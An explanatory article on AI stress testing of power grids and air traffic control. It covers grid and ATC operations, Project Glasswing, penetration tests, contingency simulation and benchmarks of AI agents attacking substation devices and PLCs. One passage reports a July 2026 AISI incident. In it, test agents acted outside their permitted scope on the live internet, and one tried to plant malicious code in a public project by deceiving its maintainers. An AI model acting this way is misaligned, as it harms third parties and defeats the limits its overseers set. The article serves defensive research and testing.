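# AI stress testing of critical systems, and the risk of AI-driven attacks on power grids and air traffic control

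## How do computers run a power grid and an air traffic control system?

AI stress testing of critical systems means using AI models to search for conditions that make essential infrastructure fail. The owner authorises the search, and engineers use the results to repair weaknesses before an accident or attack exposes them. Power grids, water works, pipelines and air traffic control all depend on software, and AI models have become good at finding serious software flaws. Attackers can also use AI models to find such flaws, without the owner's permission. The harm they could cause depends on what the computers in these systems control and what else could prevent a false command from causing a blackout.

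Computers in a power grid move equipment directly. For example, a message from a control room can open a switch a hundred miles away. In air traffic control, computers mostly give information to controllers, who then speak to pilots.

Engineers call the computers that monitor and control physical equipment operational technology (OT), to distinguish them from the information technology (IT) that handles an office's documents, payments and mail. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security*, a standard reference published in 2023 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives examples of OT ranging from factory controllers to building ventilation and transport systems.

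### From the generator to the home

A turbine in a power station spins a generator, which typically produces electricity at 10,000 to 25,000 volts. A transformer beside the station raises this to hundreds of thousands of volts for the long-distance lines, because a higher voltage reduces the energy lost as heat. Power is voltage times current, and the heat loss in a wire is proportional to the square of the current, so ten times the voltage carries the same power with a tenth of the current and a hundredth of the loss. Near a town, the line enters a substation, where transformers change the voltage and switches connect or disconnect lines. Local lines then carry the power through the streets at several thousand volts, and a last transformer, on a pole or in a metal box, lowers the voltage to the 120 or 230 volts of a household socket.

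Computers operate at almost every point on this route. Inside the power station, a control system keeps fuel, steam and water within limits, often using programmable logic controllers (PLCs), small industrial computers that read sensors and drive pumps, valves or switches. The control system works in loops. For example, a sensor measures the water level in a boiler, the controller compares the reading with a target called the set point, and a valve opens or closes to reduce the difference. Some loops repeat every few milliseconds.

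Grid operators also have to coordinate equipment at thousands of sites, many of which have no staff. They do this with SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), software for monitoring and controlling distant equipment. A server in the control centre requests data from each site at fixed intervals; NIST gives 5 seconds and 60 seconds as examples. A small computer at the site replies with voltages, currents and switch positions, which the operator sees on a diagram of the network. To open a circuit breaker, the operator selects it and sends a command over a radio, telephone or fibre link to the substation's computer, which operates the breaker.

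Other control-room software combines thousands of these readings into one consistent estimate of the state of the network, even when some are missing or wrong. It then simulates contingencies, meaning the loss of one or more components, such as a line or a generator. Operators therefore know before a line fails whether neighbouring lines could carry the extra load.

When a tree touches a high-voltage line, the short circuit can damage equipment long before the control centre's next poll, let alone before a person reacts. Protective relays are devices that measure current and voltage on the spot and, when they detect a dangerous condition, trigger a breaker within a fraction of a second to disconnect the equipment. Such devices usually have local programming, as NIST notes, and can act without an instruction from the control centre, so they are a strong defence against bad commands from there.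 Their own settings also matter, because a badly set relay can cut off a healthy line or leave a faulty one connected.

### Why supply has to match demand every second

The wires of a grid store almost no energy. Batteries and reservoirs store energy, but something has to trigger them to release it. Until then, when someone switches on a kettle, a generator has to produce the extra power at that moment.

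Conventional generators across a large region turn in step, producing a current that alternates at 60 hertz (cycles per second) in North America and 50 in Europe. If demand rises above supply, the missing energy is drawn from the motion of the generators' heavy rotors, which slow down; if supply exceeds demand, they speed up. Frequency therefore shows whether supply and demand are balanced across the whole region, which engineers call an interconnection. It stays constant as long as generation equals customers' demand plus losses, according to *Balancing and Frequency Control (Part 1)*, a reference text from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets the continent's reliability standards.

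The grid's frequency changes at a rate of f × (supply − demand) / 2E, where f is the normal frequency and E is the energy stored in the spinning machines. In a 60-hertz region that generates 100,000 megawatts, the rotors might hold the equivalent of five seconds of that output, or 500,000 megawatt-seconds. If a 2,000-megawatt power station disconnects, the frequency starts to fall at 60 × 2,000 / 1,000,000, or 0.12 hertz per second. With no response, it would fall by one hertz in about eight seconds.

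In practice several responses follow. Governors, which are speed regulators on the turbines, admit more steam or water within seconds. Slower, centralised corrections come from the balancing authorities, the organisations that match supply and demand within one area. North America has over 100 of them, and high-voltage tie-lines connect each one to its neighbours. A balancing authority's computer calculates its area control error every few seconds:

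area control error = (actual − scheduled exports) − 10B × (actual − scheduled frequency)

B is a negative number, in megawatts per tenth of a hertz, that sets how much the area must help correct a drift in the interconnection's frequency. If B is −100, exports are on schedule and the frequency has fallen to 59.95 hertz, the error is −50 megawatts, and the computer raises the set points of local generators by a total of about 50 megawatts. Reliability coordinators oversee the balancing authorities and watch a wider area. NERC compares their relationship with the balancing authorities to that between air traffic controllers and pilots.

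If these corrections fall short, relays disconnect blocks of customers to keep power flowing to the rest. Generators also disconnect automatically when the frequency strays too far, because running off-speed can damage them, and each disconnection deepens the shortage. This can cause a cascading failure, in which each lost component overloads or disconnects others. Grid operators hold reserves so that customers normally don't notice the loss of even a large power station. An attacker who wants a blackout therefore has to create an imbalance larger or faster than the reserves can cover.

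### One flight, from filed plan to landing

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) controls about 45,000 flights a day in the United States. For an airline flight, the process starts when the airline files a flight plan, a message that lists the aircraft, its equipment, the route, the speed and the altitude. Airlines can generally file up to 22 hours and 59 minutes ahead. According to the FAA's (2025) filing guide for airlines and planning services, the agency's software then checks the message and returns an acceptance or a rejection. Some rejections have simple causes, such as an aircraft identification that begins with a number, which the domestic system cannot take.

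Duplicate flight plans cause more serious trouble. If an airline files twice for the same flight and the two plans differ slightly in time or route, the software accepts both, and the pilot and the controller may work from different ones. As a result, the FAA warns, aircraft have made turns that controllers did not expect. This can happen without a flaw in the code or an attacker.

The main software for this job is En Route Automation Modernization (ERAM), which controllers use at all 20 high-altitude control centres in the continental United States. ERAM may give the pilot a different route from the one the airline filed, because it takes account of congestion and weather, as Flying's *Flight Plan Route* explains. The flight plan usually appears on controllers' screens about 46 minutes before departure. After that, the airline has to telephone to change it instead of sending a message.

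Before leaving, the crew also reads the notices to pilots, known as NOTAMs, which list hazards such as closed runways and equipment outages. The notice system neither tracks aircraft nor carries controllers' voices, but when it failed in January 2023, the FAA ordered a nationwide ground stop, which keeps aircraft from taking off. Flying's *DOT Completes Phase 1 of NOTAM System Overhaul* attributes the failure to an accidental file deletion. Thousands of users moved to a replacement service in April 2026, according to General Aviation News' *First Phase of NOTAM Overhaul Completed* (2026).

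AVweb's *Well Structured ATC* describes the three kinds of facility that then handle the flight. Controllers in the airport tower direct taxiing and clear the aircraft for takeoff. Within a minute or two they hand the flight to a terminal radar facility, which manages climbing and descending traffic within roughly 40 miles of the airport. Once the aircraft is higher and farther out, an en route centre takes over, then perhaps another. The order reverses near the destination. In 2015 the country had 515 towers, 161 terminal radar facilities and 21 en route centres, plus two combined facilities, according to the FAA's *National Airspace System (NAS) Overview* (2015).

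Controllers at the terminal facilities and the centres mostly cannot see the aircraft, so they rely on two main sources of surveillance. Ground radar sends out radio pulses and picks up both the echo from the aircraft's body and a coded reply from its transponder, an onboard radio that reports identity and altitude. In the newer method, ADS-B (Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast), the aircraft works out its position from navigation satellites and broadcasts it about once a second. ERAM combines these reports with the flight plan and shows the controller a moving label with the aircraft's name, altitude and destination. It also warns of possible conflicts between aircraft. The software runs on two identical channels so that no single fault stops it, and it lets controllers track 1,900 aircraft at once, according to the FAA's *En Route Automation Modernization (ERAM)*.

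Controllers instruct pilots mainly by voice. The controller's voice travels over a telecommunications network to a radio that may stand on a distant mountain top, because aviation radio needs a clear line of sight. Radar data comes back over the same network, so air traffic control is hard to run without it. The FAA counted over 8,500 communications, navigation and surveillance facilities at more than 4,000 sites, and about 25,000 telecommunications services linking them. It requires availability of up to 0.9999971 for the critical services, or about a minute and a half of outage a year. L3Harris (2026), the contractor that runs the network, lists voice, video, radar, weather and flight data among the network's traffic.

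The nationwide ground stop of 13 November 2026 began in the network, not in the radar or the flight-plan software. The contractor said that two types of router could not work together (Hanson, 2026, *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*).

At the end of the flight, terminal controllers line up the arriving aircraft at safe distances, ground radio beacons guide each one towards the runway, and a tower controller clears it to land. Computers on the ground do not steer the aircraft at any point in the flight. NIST gives air traffic control as an example of a system too complex for simple automatic control, where people have to judge whether each action serves the larger purpose. A computer failure on the ground takes away information and reduces capacity, but pilots still fly their aircraft and controllers can fall back on procedures.

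### How OT differs from an office network

The most visible difference between OT and office equipment is how long they last. According to NIST, office equipment lasts three to five years, while OT lasts 10 to 15 and can last more than 20. A control system designed before today's threats existed may run on an operating system that its maker no longer supports, and it may have too little memory for encryption or malware detection.

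An office security programme usually protects confidentiality first, then the integrity of data, then availability, whereas in OT safety comes first, availability second and confidentiality last. Locking an account after several wrong passwords is sensible at a bank, but the same rule could keep a grid operator from opening a breaker in an emergency. Restarting a computer, a common fix in an office, may halt the service it runs. Operators often have to schedule an outage days or weeks ahead, which is one reason repairs are slow.

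Many OT protocols (the agreed formats in which devices exchange messages) have no authentication at any level, according to NIST, meaning they provide no proof that a message comes from its apparent sender. A controller that uses such a protocol will carry out a well-formed command from any machine that can reach it. This was reasonable when the only machines on the network belonged to the same plant and stood inside its fence. Companies later replaced the old private links with ordinary internet technology, so that managers could see production figures and suppliers could carry out maintenance remotely, but they kept the protocols that had relied on isolation. Updating one device does not fix this, because both the sender and the receiver have to support the safer version. Operators often filter traffic with a firewall instead.

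OT engineers plan for failure by installing spare controllers, second communication paths and backup control centres. These backups protect against faults that occur independently, such as a burnt-out power supply. But two identical computers running identical software will mishandle the same harmful input in the same way. NIST says that redundancy in SCADA systems may not be a sufficient defence against a malicious attack.

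Air traffic control has features of both IT and OT. Much of its equipment processes information, as an office system does, and the Air Traffic Control Association's *FAA Enterprise Network Services (FENS)* describes payroll and email running over the same network programme as radar and voice. But air traffic control tolerates as little interruption as OT does.

### Security terms, with a coffee machine

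Suppose an office coffee machine takes orders through an app and charges them to an account, but the programmer forgot to check that the number of cups is positive. An order for minus one coffee then adds the price of a coffee to the customer's balance.

The missing check is a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone make a system do what its owner did not intend. Serious software also often fails to check incoming data, and NIST includes this failure in its catalogue of OT weaknesses. An exploit is a working method of using a vulnerability. Here, the exploit is to order minus one coffee and then spend the credit. In complicated software, developing an exploit can take much longer than finding the vulnerability. A researcher may spend an afternoon finding an input that crashes a program, then need weeks to turn the crash into control of the machine, or never manage it.

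A flaw is called a zero-day while the people who could fix it do not know about it, because they have had zero days to work on a repair. Once they learn of it, they can write a patch, a software change that removes the flaw. Here, one line of code that rejects negative numbers would be enough. The patch protects only the machines that receive it, so a coffee machine that nobody updates will keep giving credit for years.

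An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools and acts over many steps towards a goal. The manufacturer could give an agent a copy of the software and a test account, and ask it to look for ways to get free drinks. The agent would read the code, spot the missing check, place the odd order, look at the new balance, try the same trick elsewhere in the menu and write up the result for the engineers. A model that only answers questions about coffee machines would not be an agent. Agents matter for security because finding a flaw usually takes many failed attempts, and an agent can make them without a person at the keyboard.

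### Four steps from a flaw to a disaster

To cause a disaster on purpose, an attacker has to find a flaw, reach the system that contains it, produce a physical effect and make that effect spread. The chance that one attempt succeeds is the product of the chances at each step, given success at the earlier steps. If those chances were 50%, 10%, 10% and 2%, to use invented figures, one attempt in 10,000 would succeed. An AI model that made finding flaws certain would only double that rate. A model that doubled the chance at every step would raise it sixteenfold, and one that made attempts easier would also increase their number. Evidence that AI is good at finding flaws is therefore weak evidence about the risk of disaster until we know something about the other steps.

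Finding the flaw is the step closest to ordinary software work. An attacker can skip it when a protocol has no authentication or an operator never changed the default password printed in the manual.

Reaching the system can be much harder, because a well-run utility separates its control network from its office network and the internet. The separation is rarely complete, since suppliers and engineers need remote access for maintenance. Attackers can also get in through radio links. NIST cites a case from 2000 in Maroochy Shire, Australia, where a man whom the local government had turned down for a job reportedly used a radio transmitter to break into the controls of a sewage system as many as 46 times. He altered data for pumping stations, and sewage spilled.

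To cause physical effects, an attacker has to understand the physical process as well as the computer. Someone who controls a PLC has to know which pump it drives and what happens when the pump stops. Relays, mechanical limits and independent safety systems may also prevent damage. NIST observes that even defenders often need OT specialists and experts in the physical process to work out such effects together. In air traffic control, a false label on a screen has no physical effect until a controller or a pilot acts on it.

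How far a failure spreads depends mostly on how the parts of the system connect. The sewage spill in Maroochy Shire could not grow this way because a failed pump in one district does not stop the pumps in the next. Grids and aviation networks are more tightly coupled. NIST describes how losing a microwave link used for SCADA could lead to a large generating unit going offline, then a substation losing power, and then an imbalance that blacks out a wide area. Hanson reported that on 13 November 2026 the FAA's early findings pointed to equipment at two sites, and instability reached 17 of its 22 en route centres. The agency found no sign of a cyberattack.

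## What does it mean for an AI model to stress test a critical system?

Stress testing by an AI model can mean searching code for vulnerabilities, attacking a network with its owner's permission, or simulating the loss of physical equipment. News reports often fail to distinguish between these three activities. A model can be good at one and useless at another, and each gives evidence about a different step between a flaw and a disaster. A code search shows whether the model can find flaws, a permitted attack shows whether it can reach the critical system, and a simulation shows how far a failure would spread.

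### Searching code for vulnerabilities

Engineers give the model a program, either as source code (the text that programmers write) or as a binary (the version the machine runs, which is much harder to read). They usually also give it an isolated computer on which to run the program and observe the results. Working as an agent, the model looks for places where the code relies on unchecked data that an outsider could control, then writes test inputs to see whether the program misbehaves.

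A flaw reported by a model has to be verified, because the report may be wrong. Suppose a program has 100,000 functions (small units of code), 50 of which have a serious flaw, and a model flags 90% of the flawed functions but also 1% of the sound ones. It will produce 45 correct reports and about 1,000 false ones, so only about 4% of its reports will be correct. Engineers therefore ask for an input that triggers the fault every time, so that anyone can reproduce it. A person then checks whether the fault matters in practice, since a crash that only the system's administrator can cause may be harmless. Finally, the program's maintainers judge how severe the flaw is and check whether they already knew about it.

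The best-known search of this kind began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic did not offer the model to the public because it feared that the model would make large-scale AI-driven cyberattacks more likely that year (Fortune, 2026). Instead, it gave selected organisations access for defensive work through Project Glasswing. The launch partners include Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software could use the model on their own systems and on open-source code, and Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. CRN's *5 Things To Know On Anthropic’s Claude Mythos And ‘Project Glasswing’* reports that the company expected partners to search code, test binaries without the source and carry out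 penetration tests. Glasswing therefore covers permitted attacks as well as code searches.

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by early June the roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and that the company was adding about 150 organisations. That is about 200 serious flaws per partner in two months. The figure counts flaws, not working exploits or repairs, and it depends on how much code the partners scanned. It also has no baseline, and the same engineers might have found many of these flaws with an older model and the same budget.

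Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), an outside review of the public evidence, found that Mythos's ability to exploit flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, but that its practical gain in finding them was unclear. In a letter to the US government that June, more than 100 security experts and executives called the Mythos models "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". If they are right, restricting one model gives defenders only a short head start.

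### Attacking a network with permission

In a penetration test, a group called a red team attacks a network with the owner's permission. The owner and the team first agree on a scope, which lists the machines the team may touch, the methods it may not use and the person to call if something breaks. An AI agent acting as the red team starts with some access, such as an ordinary employee's account, and a goal, such as reading a protected file. It explores the network and tries to move from machine to machine until it reaches the goal or runs out of time.

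In this kind of test, the AI agent looks for a route through the system, and each step on the route may look harmless. For example, a supplier's maintenance account may use the same password as an office computer, and that computer may have a forgotten link to the control network. To confirm the route, the testers can plant a file that the agent could read only by reaching the end of it, and then replay the agent's logs. The owner then blocks one step and checks that the route no longer works.

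Many tests use a cyber range, a simulated network, instead of a live one. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests the most capable models, describes its ranges in its *Incident Report*. An agent works alone over many steps on a challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data. Testers can reset the range and repeat the attempt to measure a success rate, whereas an attack on a live network may happen only once. But a range can be easier to attack than a real utility, where staff may notice the intruder. The Decoder reported that AISI is building harder ranges with active defences.

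### The test on classified US systems

Mark Warner, vice-chair of the US Senate Intelligence Committee, described a permitted attack at a hearing on 11 June 2026. He said that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours, not weeks, and attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who heads the National Security Agency (NSA) and US Cyber Command.

Twelve days later, an unnamed official gave the Associated Press a narrower account, published in *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Finley, 2026). The official confirmed that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had run tests through Glasswing. The official said the model had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but added that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

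The two accounts differ over exploitation, which can take weeks or fail. Both are weak evidence, since Warner was repeating what a general had told him and the official spoke anonymously. The narrower account seems more likely. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* reports that Shashank Joshi, who quoted Warner in The Economist, later wrote that it would be a mistake to take the words literally and that the result surely depended on other tools and very particular conditions. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*, pointed out that the agencies were testing their own defences and that nobody has claimed the exercise compromised a real system. By the time Joshi wrote this clarification, social media users had turned the quotation into news of a breach at the NSA.

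Even by the narrower account, a model quickly found flaws in systems that their owners had strong reasons to secure. How far this result applies to a power grid depends on what access the model had at the start, which neither Warner nor the official described. A model that starts with the source code or an account inside the network has not shown that it can break in from outside.

### Do results on common software carry over to OT?

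Operating systems, browsers and popular open-source programs are the easiest places for an AI model to look for flaws. Much of their code is public, researchers have published explanations of thousands of past flaws, and a copy runs on any cheap computer. A protective relay is harder to test. The manufacturer usually keeps the code secret, the processor may be an unusual one, and a realistic test needs the device itself or a good imitation of it. The model has also seen far fewer examples in training. None of Glasswing's launch partners mainly makes relays or PLCs, so a large count of flaws from those partners provides little direct evidence about such products.

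Some of the skill of finding flaws in ordinary software carries over to industrial systems. Many SCADA servers run on an ordinary operating system, and an intruder may first cross an office network that uses standard IT. Programmers of industrial devices also make familiar mistakes. A relay can fail to check the length of an incoming message, just as a browser can. But where an OT protocol has no authentication, skill at finding zero-days adds little compared with knowledge of the physical process.

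Results from direct tests have changed quickly. Mythos Preview could not complete AISI's industrial range, Cooling Tower, although AISI cautioned that this did not necessarily show that the model was bad at attacking OT. The Decoder reported that a newer version of Mythos then completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that in October 2026, AI models met every objective in eight scenarios in an isolated OT laboratory run by the consulting firm Booz Allen. The gap between common software and OT is therefore real, but one model's failure on industrial equipment does not reliably predict what its successor can do.

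### Simulating the loss of equipment

The third activity can be done without hacking. Engineers start with a forecast of demand and a mathematical model of the grid, which lists every line, transformer and generator with its limits. A program removes one or more components and calculates how the power redistributes. The removal counts as a finding if it overloads a line, lowers the voltage too far or cuts off customers. Engineers confirm each finding in a slower, more detailed simulation that includes the relays and the second-to-second behaviour of generators. They also check whether operators would have time to intervene.

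Planners usually require the grid to survive the loss of any single component, a rule called N-1, where N is the number of components. Suppose two lines supply a town that needs 150 megawatts, and each can carry 100. Normally each carries 75. If one fails, the other has to carry all 150 and overloads, so the supply violates N-1 even though both lines are within their limits in normal operation. With a third line of the same size, each carries 50, and after one failure the remaining two carry 75 each. The supply now satisfies N-1, but losing any two lines still overloads the last one.

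Planners study some double failures, but the number of combinations grows very fast. A grid of 1,000 components has 1,000 possible single failures, 499,500 pairs and 166,167,000 triples. If one simulation takes a tenth of a second, a computer can check every single failure in under two minutes and every pair in about 14 hours, but the triples take 192 days. With 10,000 components, the triples would take more than 500 years. Faster computers help, but the results also change whenever demand shifts or a generator stops for maintenance.

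The N-1 rule is sensible if failures are independent. Suppose each component fails at random for one hour a year. A year has 8,760 hours, so any particular pair would fail in the same hour about once in 8,760 years. If 100 of the 499,500 pairs were dangerous, one of them would fail by chance about once in 88 years, and a planner might accept that. This reasoning is weaker for storms, because one storm can bring down several lines. It doesn't apply to deliberate attacks, because an attacker who knew the 100 pairs could choose one and disable both components.

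AI can help by ranking the combinations by risk. Engineers train a model on combinations they have already simulated, and it learns to predict which others are likely to be dangerous. If the model places the dangerous triples in the top 0.1% of its ranking, the engineers need to simulate only 166,167 of them, which takes less than five hours.

However, a ranking cannot prove that the low-ranked triples are safe. If engineers simulate 3,000 of them at random and none causes a failure, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 is dangerous, but with 166 million triples, that could still be as many as about 166,000.

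Such a method helps both sides. Defenders can use the ranking to decide where to build a line, hold more reserve or guard a substation, and one repair may remove many dangerous combinations at once. An attacker needs only one combination that the defenders have missed or not yet fixed. But the defenders have an accurate model of the grid and know the current power flows, while an outsider has to steal or guess this information. The attacker also has to reach every component in the combination at nearly the same time. Ranking therefore probably helps defenders more, provided they keep the grid model and the ranking secret.

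A software flaw can cause many failures at once, a case that lists of pairs and triples miss. If 200 substations use the same relay with the same flaw, one exploit might disable equipment at all of them. Engineers can therefore use the results of a code search to decide what to simulate, such as the failure of every device of one type at once. If the simulation results in a blackout, they can patch the software or change the physical design. In *The cybersecurity treadmill has a speed limit. AI is blowing past it*, Steffenson, a portfolio manager at Idaho National Laboratory, takes the design approach, arguing that operators should identify the functions that must not fail and make it impossible for any digital attack to cause the worst failures. For example, a mechanical device can stop a turbine from spinning too fast, whatever its computer commands.

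Air traffic engineers can run similar simulations, in which they remove a radar, a radio site or a network link and calculate how many aircraft the controllers could still handle. They look for lost capacity rather than an overloaded power line. A test on a replica that included both types of router might have prevented the ground stop of 13 November 2026.

### The US Energy Department's work

The US Department of Energy pursues several of these uses. In November 2026 its officials said that AI was helping to find grid vulnerabilities and to model how critical systems depend on one another, according to Federal News Network's *Energy Department leans on AI to harden the grid, military installations* (2026). A model of the grid alone can miss feedback loops between these systems. For example, a gas-fired power station needs a pipeline, and the pipeline may need electricity to move the gas,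 so a local power failure can leave the station short of fuel.

The department also runs a programme called AI-FORTS with its national laboratories, utilities and universities. Its aims include developing stress-testing methods for AI-enabled attacks, providing AI tools for defenders and protecting the AI systems that utilities use, according to the Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence For Operationally Resilient Technologies and Systems*. Sandia National Laboratories' *Multiple teams receive funding to protect energy infrastructure against AI-enabled threats* describes an award that funds AI-enhanced emulated testbeds, which imitate grid equipment in software.

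Work on physical contingencies falls partly under the Genesis Mission, the department's wider AI initiative. The initiative chose Arizona State University to lead the development of a tool that uses AI to speed up scenario planning for the grid (ASU News, *ASU awarded DOE Genesis Mission grant for electrical grid reliability research*, 2026). It also funds tools for faster interconnection studies (Larson, *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, 2026), in which engineers simulate how connecting a new power station or large customer would affect the grid.

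Some of the department's other projects sound like stress tests but serve a different purpose. Sandia's C2E2 system detects attacks and locates their source, with 95% accuracy according to the Department of Energy's *CESER and Sandia National Lab are Using AI* (2026). It also cuts the time needed to prepare grid data from two months to a few hours. Even at that accuracy, a detector could tire its operators with false alarms. If it made one judgement a minute and wrongly raised the alarm 5% of the time, it would produce 72 false alarms a day. Sandia plans to study hallucinations next, because data invented by the AI could hide a real attack or falsely indicate one. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's Mjölnir testbed is for testing AI rather than the grid. Engineers there evaluate AI models meant for grid planning and operations, according to the Department of Energy's *CESER and Lawrence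 Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026).

### When the test itself is dangerous

A test on live equipment, unlike a simulation, can trip a breaker. Programmers expect web servers to receive malformed messages, but an old PLC may have received messages from only one SCADA server since its installation, and its small memory and simple network software may not cope with anything else. Even a harmless query that asks each device to identify itself can make such a PLC freeze or restart. The pump it controls may then stop, or keep running when it should not. A crash during a test is a useful result in an office, but in a water works it may be the accident the owner wanted to prevent.

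AI agents add to this danger because they work fast and try many things. Engineers can reduce it by testing a spare device on a bench, by waiting for a planned shutdown, or by only recording traffic on the live network. Each precaution has a drawback. A spare device may run a different version of the software, for example, and testing it will not reveal undocumented connections in the live system.

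An agent can also act outside the permitted scope of a test, as AISI discovered in July 2026 while comparing two cyber ranges in 122 runs with seven models. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system, and AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. Across 10 of the runs, agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive its maintainers. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

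Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, took 17 of the 19 out-of-scope actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (3%). These percentages are not general rates of misbehaviour, because most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by one agent, and the runs were not independent, since later agents found and reused what an earlier one had left behind.

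The conditions were also unusual, because AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the models' full ability. Nobody had told the agents to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules, but agents also went out of scope in runs where they had what they needed. AISI could not say when, or to what extent, the agent understood that its targets were real, and described the evidence so far as mixed.

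The agents used an internet connection that the testers had left open, and did not break out of AISI's sandbox, the isolated environment that separates a test from other systems. A utility could make the same mistake if it connected a replica of its control network to the real one, even just to download updates. An agent trying to open a breaker might then find a real breaker easier to reach than the simulated one.

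AISI concluded that containment should not depend on a model respecting its limits. It is tightening its control of internet access, adding monitoring that can block an action during a run, and checking that agents can solve each task by the intended route. In October 2026, US agencies led by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the NSA issued voluntary guidance on securing such sandboxes (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). For OT, the simplest safeguard is to keep the replica completely disconnected from the working plant. If the test has to use live equipment, an engineer should be able to cut off the agent at once, and the plant needs safety devices that the agent cannot reach.

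## How well do AI models attack industrial equipment in tests?

In tests, the best AI models can usually send a valid command to industrial equipment once they have network access to it. They succeed less often at using that command to cause a lasting physical effect.

Four tests from 2026 measured different parts of an attack. *CritBench* (Keppler, Gstür and Hagenmeyer, 2026) gave AI models tasks on imitation substation devices. In *PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), AI agents attacked real PLCs that controlled simulated processes. *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reported on a study in which the security company Frenos asked models to write attack plans. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives the latest results for Cooling Tower, the institute's cyber range with office and industrial sections.

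| Test | What the model started with | What counted as success | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CritBench, live tasks | Network access to imitation substation devices | A correct answer or a changed device state | GPT-5.1 with specialised tools: 98.1% |
| PLCBench | Network access to a real PLC | A harmful condition that lasted 30 seconds in a simulated process | GPT 5.5: 38 of 48 runs (79%) |
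| Frenos | Information about a target | A complete attack plan, which nobody carried out | Three unnamed models: about 90% |
| Cooling Tower | A foothold in a simulated network | The whole attack, from the foothold to the final goal | A later version of Mythos Preview: 3 of 10 attempts |

These percentages are not comparable because each test starts and stops at a different point in an attack. A model could write an excellent plan but fail to carry it out, or control a PLC easily but never find a way to reach one.

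### Tasks on a digital substation

In an older substation, copper wires carry each measurement to a relay and each trip signal to a breaker. In a digital substation, the devices send these as messages over a local network, in formats set by the international standard IEC 61850. Keppler, Gstür and Hagenmeyer, at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, wrote 81 tasks about digital substations and tested five models on them.

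In 30 of the tasks, the agent answers questions about configuration files, such as how many protective functions a relay has. In another 30, it answers questions about recordings of network traffic. In the remaining 21, called live tasks, it communicates with a simulated substation device. Some live tasks only require the agent to list what the device contains, while others require it to open a breaker or change the threshold at which a relay reacts. A separate program then reads the device's internal state, so the agent gets no credit for just saying that it opened the breaker.

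The models attempted the tasks both with an ordinary command line and with ready-made functions for reading and sending substation messages. On the live tasks, the functions raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 from 60.1% to 98.1%. They raised the score of Qwen3.5, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision), from 25.5% to 82.4%. The gap between the two models shrank from 35 percentage points to 16. On configuration files, GPT-5.1 scored about 95% with or without the functions.

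Much of the difficulty was therefore in the message formats. The models already knew the standard's vocabulary, but without the functions they had to build each message by trial and error. This matters for estimates of risk because once a programmer has written such functions, any model can use them.

The paper's text describes weaker performance than its table shows. It reports low accuracy on the live tasks with the greatest potential impact, such as disabling a relay's protection or faking a measurement, and says agents repeatedly tried to change values they could only read. That description cannot apply to GPT-5.1 with the specialised functions, which lost only 1.9% of the available credit on the 21 live tasks. Failing a single task outright would have lowered its score by 4.8%.

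The description does fit the other runs. Without the functions, GPT-5.1 lost the equivalent of 8.4 tasks and Qwen3.5 lost 15.6. With the functions, Qwen3.5 still lost 3.7 tasks and GPT-5 nano, the smallest model, lost 9. Most likely, weaker models and models without tools failed the hardest tasks, while the strongest model with good tools completed nearly every task.

The paper is also inconsistent about average success across all tasks, which is 77.8% with the functions and 58.1% without them in the text, but about 83% and 65% for the five models in the table. The text and table may be based on different sets of runs. The improvement is 18 to 20 percentage points either way, so the conclusion about tools still holds.

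A typical GPT-5.1 run took 25 seconds and cost about three cents. But the devices existed only in software, and Keppler and colleagues acknowledge that an imitation cannot replace research on the manufacturers' own relay software. When an agent "opened a breaker", it changed a stored value without interrupting any current or affecting other equipment.

### From an accepted command to a physical effect

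Suppose someone breaks into the controls of a heating system and tries to overheat a room. The computer can accept their commands without the room overheating. If they change only the number on the display, the boiler carries on as before. If they switch the boiler to full power, the thermostat may switch it back a second later. If they raise the thermostat's target, the room gets warmer, but a safety cut-out may stop the boiler before the room overheats.

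A PLC, which runs its control loop repeatedly, behaves similarly. An attacker's change may have no connection to the process, or the program may overwrite it in the next cycle. If the change lasts, the control loop may compensate for it, and protective logic may push the process back towards safety. To cause damage, an attacker has to overcome all of this and keep the process in a dangerous state long enough.

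Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) describes the security company Kaspersky's review of about 40 attacks on industrial organisations in the second quarter of 2026. Most involved ordinary office crime such as phishing and ransomware. In the few that reached machinery, the outcome depended on whether the human attacker understood the equipment well enough to break it. One intruder at an Israeli food producer destroyed the compressors of a refrigeration system, and engineers needed most of a week to rebuild it.

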